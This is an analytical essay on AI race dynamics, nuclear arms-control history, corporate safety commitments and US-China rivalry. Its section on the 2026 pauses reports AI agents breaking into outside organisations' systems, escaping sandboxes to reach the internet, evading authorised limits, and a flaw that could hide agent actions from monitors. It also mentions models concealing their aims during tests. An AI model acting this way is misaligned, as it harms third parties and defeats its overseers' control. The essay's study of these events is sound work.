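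### The Baruch Plan

For a few months in 1946, governments discussed a much bigger step, putting atomic energy under international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the attempt for lessons about AI and other new technologies.

In March of that year, a committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a UN authority that would own all the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. States could still operate power stations, using fuel the authority supplied. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no state would be far behind if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a phased transition.

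President Harry Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. On 14 June Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members were there to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His version was tougher than the committee's. It promised swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council members' veto on atomic matters. The plan would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the Americans would keep their bombs.

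The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The American and Soviet bomb programmes had continued throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two arsenals held more than 10,000 warheads.

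Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one wouldn't have saved the plan. One cause was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan asked Moscow to reveal both at the start, and Washington could still withdraw afterward.

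Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb in the Soviet Union, and might have weakened Stalin's hold on a closed society. Looser inspection would have left room for a secret programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

Neither leadership wanted the plan very much. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for years, partly because they thought Soviet industry was too backward to build one sooner. Historians think Stalin was determined to have a bomb and unlikely to accept any kind of control. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

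General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, opposed the plan. He held that the United States could give up the bomb only after enforceable rules had outlawed war itself, which he doubted would ever happen. Groves used the idea that peace must come first as a reason to keep building bombs. The same idea can keep a government building AI without restraint if it concludes that restraint is pointless until its rival changes.

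Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement. Some of those they list amount to a settlement of the rivalry, such as a Soviet Union content with a junior position in the world, or fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. Others would have left the rivalry in place, such as equality in both nuclear and conventional arms, which would have made a fair bargain easier to find, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race. The case therefore doesn't show that an agreement required settling the rivalry, though that would surely have helped.

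As the talks failed, American generals and newspaper columnists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Even Bertrand Russell, who wanted to abolish war, wanted the United States to threaten one. Truman's government did not attack. The public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners didn't know where to find the Soviet facilities. So rivalry over a new technology created pressure for a preventive war, which was avoided partly by chance.

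### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray based a general theory on failures like this one. He argued that governments need arms control when they are hostile, but their hostility stops them from agreeing to it. Once they are on good terms they can agree easily, but then an agreement hardly matters. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, summarizes the theory as saying that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray relied mainly on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the Soviet-American nuclear arms talks that began in 1969, and concluded that agreements had reflected the state of relations without influencing it.

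If Gray is right about AI, diplomats who try to limit it before they settle the rivalry are wasting their time. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control* (Payne, 2020), an admiring account of Gray's work, finds some support in the views of Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary. Brown thought political relations had determined the fate of arms control much more than the reverse. He also said of the Soviets that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". This counts against hopes that one side's restraint will prompt the other's, and the biological weapons programmes are a good example. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which Payne co-founded, restated the position in August, arguing that America's rivals use arms control to gain advantages over it.

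The Baruch Plan fits the paradox well. So does the Biological Weapons Convention, which the powers could sign because nobody would check whether they complied. The deepest cuts in nuclear arms came only when the Cold War was ending.

The agreements of 1963 are harder for Gray to explain. The hotline and the test ban came less than a year after the superpowers had nearly gone to war. Someone defending the paradox could reply that the fright over Cuba had already improved relations. That may well be true, but it concedes that enemies need only a brief easing of tension to reach a useful agreement. A defender could also reply that neither agreement mattered much because the arms race went on. But if any agreement counts as unimportant just because rivals could reach it, no evidence could refute the paradox. Both agreements were important for safety, since the hotline gave leaders a faster way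 to prevent an accidental war and the test ban kept radioactive material out of children's bones.

The talks that began in 1969 led to a first set of agreements in 1972, including strict limits on missile defences that both sides kept for decades. These agreements restricted the powers' own weapons while they were still rivals. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes that the talks did little to reduce existing arsenals but argues that they prepared the way for later treaties that did. Gray's followers would attribute the later treaties to the Soviet collapse, which fits the timing.

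The paradox therefore holds best for agreements that require a state to accept a weaker position than its rival or to open its secrets to inspection. Enemies have been able to agree on measures that make both sides safer without changing their relative strength. The paradox does not apply to locks and similar safeguards, because a state can adopt them without any agreement.

### Would the same approach work for superintelligence?

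People who draw comfort from the nuclear record rely on the facts that each country could make its own weapons safer without the other's help and that partial success was enough to avoid disaster. Critics doubt that either would be true of superintelligence.

A developer might align its own system alone, much as the United States fitted locks to its own bombs. The United States could do this because the technical problem was fairly easy. Engineers knew how to build a lock, and a bomb can't resist one. Zaidi and Dafoe note that accidents with nuclear weapons are probably easier to manage than accidents with AI, because bombs aren't intelligent systems that adapt. Whether a developer can make AI safe alone depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and the Cold War offers no evidence about that.

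The second point matters more for the adoption reading. The Pentagon has listed 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. One explosion would have been terrible, but humanity would probably have survived it unless it set off a war. The non-proliferation treaty was a success even though several states acquired the bomb after 1968. If one badly aligned superintelligence anywhere could destroy everyone, a treaty with that record would be a failure. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of aligning their system, the chance that all ten succeeded would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

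Defenders of the comparison reply that the non-proliferation system could have been strict enough if governments had set it up before anyone had the bomb, and that nobody has built a superintelligence yet. They add that partial success would be enough if well-aligned systems could contain a badly aligned one. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws on the events of 1946 to suggest that limited enforcement aimed at particular dangers may be far more feasible than one powerful authority. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, but in 1957 governments founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which still inspects nuclear sites.

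Other differences between the technologies mostly make AI harder to control. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies are developing AI all over the world, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. Outsiders can also detect a bomb test more easily than a training run. A nuclear state could stop competing once it was able to retaliate after any attack, because more warheads would add little. States may never feel able to stop competing over AI, because there is no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less sharply opposed interests, though the claim about interests looks weaker now.

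The nuclear record may also be less reassuring than it seems. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of avoiding one in all of them would still have been 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence that the weapons were safe. Bennett, writing on how to study the risk of nuclear war, argues that close study of incidents such as the Cuban crisis can reveal how a war might start by accident or misunderstanding. Such study can't establish how often similar incidents would end badly, because each happened only once.

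## Has competition over AI reduced work on safety?

Competition has weakened some of AI developers' safety promises. It is much less clear that developers do less safety work than they would without rivals, and in the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most advanced work after their systems misbehaved. Most of this evidence concerns rivalry between companies. There is less evidence that rivalry between the United States and China has made developers less careful, and much of it consists of officials' statements.

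### What anyone could measure

A decline in safety work could show up in how much developers spend on it, how many people they assign to it, how long they test a model before release, what they promise in public, or how often they delay a release over safety concerns.

Spending can be a misleading measure of safety work. Suppose a company's safety budget grows from $100 million to $200 million while its total budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion. Safety spending has doubled, but its share of the budget has fallen from 10% to 2%. Whether this is a decline depends on how much more safety work the larger systems need. Companies also decide for themselves what counts as safety spending, and some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, serves both alignment and the product.

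Outsiders learn about AI companies' safety budgets and staffing mostly from company promises and resignations. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, left in May 2024, saying that it had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put new products ahead of safety. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike had fallen out with the company's leaders, but he was well placed to know what his team received.

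Testing time is easier to compare between models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had for safety tests from several months to days, and its sources blamed the pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process quicker. Both accounts could be true, since a company can run more tests in less time. But one person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

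*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave seven developers in the summer of 2025 for their preparations against extreme risks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, and Google DeepMind got a D−. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek all failed, and the two Chinese developers scored zero.

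These grades suggest that developers were badly prepared, but not that competition was the reason or that they had once been better prepared. Developers nearer the front mostly scored higher, which loosely fits the race models, since a leader can take precautions with less risk of being overtaken. But the grades also depend on developers' stated strategies, so a company that discloses little will score badly whatever it does in private.

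### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that competition has eroded safety work is in published commitments, where companies have described its effect in writing. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

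The reasoning behind this provision is that a safeguard achieves less once a rival has released a system without it. If one company's model will help anyone with a cyberattack, another company's model prevents fewer attacks by refusing. This argument is reasonable for misuse but weaker for systems that might escape their developers' control, because each additional system of that kind adds its own danger.

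In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

Armstrong and colleagues' model makes almost the same prediction, since the leading team takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead. The change also fits the adoption reading. However, Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, so the change is mostly evidence about commercial rivalry.

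A weaker promise also need not lead to weaker conduct. If a company would have broken an absolute promise under pressure, replacing it with a conditional one only makes the company look less committed. The old promise might still have helped employees hold their managers to account and given rivals a reason to expect restraint. The companies' actions when they had reason to stop are better evidence than the wording of their promises.

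### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

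OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

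The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause ended on 1 October. Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

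Outside checks on the repairs were incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations reported on 22 October finding several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

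These pauses count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce rivals, yet they paused within weeks of each other without a law or treaty forcing them to. But the circumstances that made this possible matter. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help competing developers to be careful: high trust, large gains from everyone cooperating, small losses for a company whose caution others don't match, small gains for a company that takes advantage of others' caution, and large losses for everyone if nobody is careful.

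Trust seems to have mattered little in the summer of 2026, since the companies had no agreement to pause. Dario Amodei only proposed that they pace themselves together in September. It probably mattered more that the companies had little to lose by acting alone. Eleven days is not long, and OpenAI had begun releasing its main model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September, so it had a new product to sell in the meantime. Shelving the release was a bigger sacrifice, though customers would probably have been unhappy with an agent that ignored instructions.

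Much of the harm also fell on the developers. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, note that companies normally have reasons to make safe products, including the threat of reputational damage, lawsuits and regulation. A company whose agents break into another company's systems faces all three. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and any of them could file a complaint.

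Those incentives are weaker when a danger is hard to see or falls mainly on people who never deal with the company. A model that behaved well in tests while concealing its aims wouldn't anger customers until it was too late. The pauses also dealt mainly with containment, which means keeping an agent inside its permitted environment. Better containment is valuable, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to do.

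OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A rival that had stopped because OpenAI did, and waited for the announcement before restarting, would have lost those three weeks. Such delays make restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Does rivalry with China add to the pressure?

The Trump administration began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in a race to achieve "global dominance", as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) notes. The administration gave the race as a reason to remove rules that might slow companies down. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

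But the same plan recommends government investment in research on understanding and controlling AI systems, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on systems they don't understand. National rivalry can therefore be a reason to fund some alignment research as well as to oppose regulation. This counts against the research reading, which is true only if rivalry stops such work.

Public opinion doesn't explain the official position very well. In a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a full 10. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought being the leader was important. Neither question mentioned what people might have to give up for it. When Change Research made voters choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that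 might mean ceding the lead to China (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

Some of the pressure that seems to come from national rivalry may be commercial. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that while some people who warn about China are sincere, others want government contracts, looser regulation or better returns on their investments. It quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, as saying it is an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If a company uses China as an argument against rules it would oppose anyway, it would lose a good argument when the rivalry ended but would still have a reason to oppose the rules.

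Some also dispute that China is racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of that story. The paper adds that the secrecy and controls on technology seen so far fall short of those in the nuclear arms race. But because of the security dilemma, China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

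China's rules for generative AI provide some evidence that rivalry affects regulation there. The rules, issued in July 2023, apply only to products offered to the public, so companies could keep developing AI internally without following them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that this leniency is strategic and may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. She may be right, but a government that wanted economic growth might write similar rules even if it had no foreign rivals. The United States had no comparable national law at the time, so China's rules were lenient more by European standards than by American ones.

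### What happened to the government institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus to threats such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop weapons, leaving aside subjects like bias. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

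The American change is better evidence that national rivalry has affected safety work. The renamed centre is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules and assess adversaries' AI systems. One of its first major publications was a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. But it kept the job of testing American models for dangers to national security, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Rivalry with China seems to have changed what the government tests for and whose models it examines, without ending the testing.

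The change of government in Washington could also explain the centre's new name. Trump had promised during his campaign to scrap Biden's AI policies, and many in his party disliked regulation of technology companies for reasons unrelated to China. The name doesn't indicate how much testing the centre does, so it would be more informative to compare its budget, staff and evaluations before and after June 2025.

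### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most direct conflict between military demands and an AI developer's safety rules was the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon, which already used Anthropic's models on classified networks, wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

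Anthropic refused to give in. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued the government.

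National rivalry was clearly part of the background. In an AI strategy about military dominance, issued in January, Defence Secretary Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. That made it policy to rank speed above alignment, which is close to a statement of the adoption reading.

The dispute itself is less clear evidence that competition has reduced work on safety. Surveillance of Americans has little to do with a contest against China, and officials also argued on principle that a private contractor shouldn't decide how the military uses what it buys. The limits concerned misuse rather than alignment, and if anything, the Pentagon wanted a model that did more of what its user intended.

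Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that competitive pressure does not affect all commitments equally. In the same week, it dropped its promise to pause, citing competitors, but kept its limits on military use even though it lost government business as a result. One possible reason is that a fast-growing company can estimate and survive the loss of some contracts, while pausing could mean falling behind in the whole field.

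### A race game with real players

Laboratory experiments can separate factors that occur together in the real world. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had them play rival companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end.

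The player whose company was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Suppose the maximum setback risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose safe development, each can expect 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points, so the temptation to cheat a little is very strong. But if both choose unsafe development every time, each can expect fewer than 7 points.

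Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players who proved risk-averse in a separate test didn't play more safely. The researchers then added the 10% group. Their regressions imply more unsafe play in that group, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction. More unsafe play would make sense, because at 10% two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones.

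The main finding came from a search through the data for other patterns, which covered 2,888 choices by 338 people. In the simplest version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to about 70%.

The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. In one analysis, among players whose own last choice had been safe, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. Another analysis, which adjusted for lasting differences between pairs, found an increase of only about a third, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

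The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is even weaker. The estimates support it when both players had just chosen safe development, but the effect is statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

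The experiment's biggest limitation here is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk and kept the competition constant. A group developing the technology alone would have shown how careful people are without a race. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, whereas the worst AI accidents would harm everyone. The stakes were a few pounds, and a laboratory run by hundreds of people might not behave like a single player.

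### Simulated races between governments and companies

Simulation exercises are closer to the real setting but much less controlled. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and large technology companies, each trying to develop AI that would transform society. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between projects and chooses up to two policy actions, such as signing an agreement, poaching staff or launching a cyberattack, some of which it can keep secret. When a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

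*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* collects what three organisers learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies in the games usually ended up racing. They told governments how important safety was but often gave it low priority internally. Some teams signed a treaty promising not to advance their AI until the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and the game ended badly if any of their systems proved unsafe.

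The organisers also saw national rivalry add dangers. Companies tended to side with their home governments, and the losing bloc sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. In the organisers' experience, good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, usually imposed by governments. They came to believe that the best outcomes often require an agreement that protects each state's autonomy and values. Such an agreement would leave the states as ideological rivals, so the organisers' experience supports making a deal more than ending the rivalry.

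In the games, a race between companies almost always developed when all the research was public. This conflicts with Gan's model, in which publishing every discovery would slow companies down. The players may have been less calculating than the companies in the model, or they may have expected a race because the game was about one.

That last problem affects most of the findings. Companies raced ahead in the game, but the organisers had designed it so that they would unless governments acted early. The organisers also decided on the spot what happened when players tried something unusual. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, many already working or training in AI, and all five conference games took place at events for effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI. The organisers filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They are open about all of this, and the game is mainly for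 teaching. It is a good source of ideas about how a race might go wrong, but it can't measure how much a race would reduce safety work.

### Does talk of a race change minds?

Even if rivalry doesn't directly change what developers do, talk about it might turn the public or legislators against safety rules. Researchers have tested small parts of this idea. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a 2018 experiment in which some Americans read one of three short articles and others read none. One article urged investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. The sample was 2,000 people, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

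The article about staying ahead had no detectable effect. The Musk article reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%, but the Hawking article, which gave much the same warning, had no clear effect. With three articles and two questions, one positive result could be partly due to chance. Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only whether a little more talk of a race changes the views of people who have just heard about one.

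In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed about 7,300 legislators across every American state, sending each one of six messages at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Stories, such as one about growing competition with China or one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, increased engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the organisation behind the email. Messages about economic and geopolitical competition did no better than messages about social and ethical harm.

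This suggests that the China argument doesn't attract state legislators' attention more than other arguments do. But "engagement" meant clicking a link or signing up for an online seminar, and a legislator might click on a story about China and then vote for strict rules. Congress and the White House, which handle foreign policy, might also respond more strongly to the argument than the states do.

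Talk of conflict might even lead people to expect more cooperation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study of 42 people. Those who considered a scenario of national conflict driven by AI put the chance of a mutual American and Chinese pause at 19%, compared with 13% without the scenario. With so few participants, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates also don't show whether people wanted a pause.

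### What would show that competition was the cause?

To show that competition reduces safety work, a researcher would need to know what the same developers would have done under less competition. None of the studies described here makes that comparison for real developers. The experiment with paired players had no group without a rival, the role-playing game had no comparison at all, and the survey experiments measured opinions or clicks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage it, so researchers have to establish the effect in each setting.

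Companies' own explanations are useful evidence, but not proof. When Anthropic says it changed its policy because of competitors, it is well placed to know, but it also has a reason to prefer that explanation to a less flattering one, such as that the old policy had become inconvenient. A policy can also change without any change in the number of researchers working on safety or the time they get.

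A better study would look for a sudden change in rivalry unrelated to safety, then compare developers it strongly affected with those it barely affected. It would need a consistent measure, such as days of testing per model, from before and after the change. It would also have to adjust for other changes that affect testing time, because more capable models take longer to test and developers have automated many of the tests.

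Separating national from commercial rivalry would be harder. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 suddenly convinced many Americans that China was close behind. If American developers had cut their testing soon afterwards, and those most worried about China had cut it most, that would be evidence for the adoption reading. But DeepSeek was also a cheap commercial competitor to all of those companies. R1 also came out on the day Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the model from those of the new government.

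## Can one side solve alignment while the rivalry continues?

A single laboratory could probably find a way to align advanced AI while the great powers remained rivals, since a method only has to be found once and written results are easy to share across borders. Getting every developer to use an expensive method is much harder. The leading side can be somewhat cautious without falling behind, but in late 2026 the United States was only about half a year ahead of China.

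### One discoverer is enough

The case against the research reading goes roughly like this:

1. A few laboratories have the most capable models, which are the best material for alignment research.
2. Any one of them could find a method that works.
3. It could publish the method, and rivals would probably learn of it even if it didn't.
4. A rival can use a published method without signing a treaty or trusting anyone.
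5. Therefore alignment research can succeed while the rivalry continues.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

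Steps 3 and 4 have already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then uses its scores to train the first model further. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and Alibaba reported in 2023 that it had trained its Qwen chat models the same way.

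But RLHF is an easy case. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that it also improves a model's performance, so companies had a commercial reason to copy it. It hasn't solved alignment either, since users can still trick models trained with it into ignoring their safeguards. Its adoption shows that a useful method can spread between rivals, but is little evidence that they would copy one that only makes a product slower or more expensive.

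Knowledge about capabilities also spreads quickly between the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and reuse efficiency tricks that American companies have already shown to work. They also read researchers' blog posts, and some ideas spread at parties in San Francisco. If companies can't keep valuable secrets for long, alignment results that they want to share should spread at least as fast. Researchers elsewhere can also examine Chinese models, because most Chinese developers let anyone download their best ones.

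Rivalry could still damage the research. If Washington moved the best models into secret facilities, most alignment researchers outside would lose access to them. The bigger problem is that a race may leave researchers too little time. In that case, the research's success depends on whether anyone can slow development, which is mostly a question about adoption.

### What rivals could safely share

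Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. But most American safety research has no foreign co-author, so it would largely continue if cooperation with China stopped.

Official cooperation carries more risk. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work in four technical areas would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

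| Area | What cooperation could reveal or allow | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data-centre security; hidden flaws that let a state fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | Very little, because they record what both sides already know; a state may push rules that suit its own companies | Easier |
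| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Details of national systems; computing power that a partner could misuse | Harder |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Ways to draw out a model's full abilities; knowledge of cyber or biological weapons | Harder |

The difficulty varies widely within each area. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers reveals little of military value, while testing whether it can attack a power grid may require a description of the grid. Inspectors could check facts that both sides have agreed to disclose, as the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory using only certified cameras of limited resolution.

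The four areas would help governments test systems, write common rules and check each other's claims, but none is mainly about giving an AI system the right aims. Work on those aims might be harder to share officially, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better, such as RLHF, also makes it more useful to an army. But if a method can be used from a published description, no official programme is needed to share it, as with the early locks on nuclear weapons.

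### Would a state align its own AI anyway?

Publishing an alignment method doesn't oblige anyone to use it, but the usual argument is that states would do so out of self-interest. Governments want advanced AI because it would give them power, and a system that ignored their orders would not. Washington and Beijing would therefore each want their own AI aligned, whatever the other did.

This argument is strong when failures are obvious, because no army would keep a drone that attacked its own side. It is weaker when a system seems obedient in tests and the government must decide how much to pay for greater certainty.

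The scores from the earlier two-state game give a rough idea of how a government might decide. Victory was worth 10, defeat −10 and disaster −90. Moving one percentage point of probability from disaster to victory therefore raises the expected score by 1, while moving one point from victory to defeat lowers it by 0.2. With these scores, a precaution is worth taking if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than a fifth of the amount it adds to the risk of defeat.

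Suppose six months of extra testing would make defeat 20 percentage points more likely. The testing is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of disaster by more than four points. A government that thinks the total risk is 3% will skip it, even if the true risk is 20% and the testing would have halved it. If the delay made defeat 60 points more likely, the government would have to believe that testing cut the risk by more than 12 points.

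So a self-interested state will do only as much alignment work as it thinks it needs, which may be far too little. Convincing evidence of danger would help, and one laboratory could produce it on its own. In an interview in early 2025, Amodei said the existing arguments were enough to worry him but not enough to make two competing superpowers stop, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*.

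Self-interest also favours only AI that obeys the state, which could still use it to attack its neighbours or oppress its own citizens.

### Using a lead to pay for safety

Amodei has long argued that democracies can develop AI carefully only if they are ahead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed the alliance that Nathan Robinson attacks in Current Affairs. Its members would secure their supply of chips, build AI quickly and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. They would then use military superiority and a share of AI's benefits to win other countries over. In the 2025 interview with Schneider for ChinaTalk, he was more specific about safety. Xataka reports that he wanted export controls to keep the United States two years ahead of China, with part of that time going to safeguards.

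His September 2026 essay asks companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, which he calls pacing. It doesn't mean stopping training. He sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Amodei compares it to the banking supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
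2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first two steps don't require China's agreement, but China's progress limits how far they can go. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

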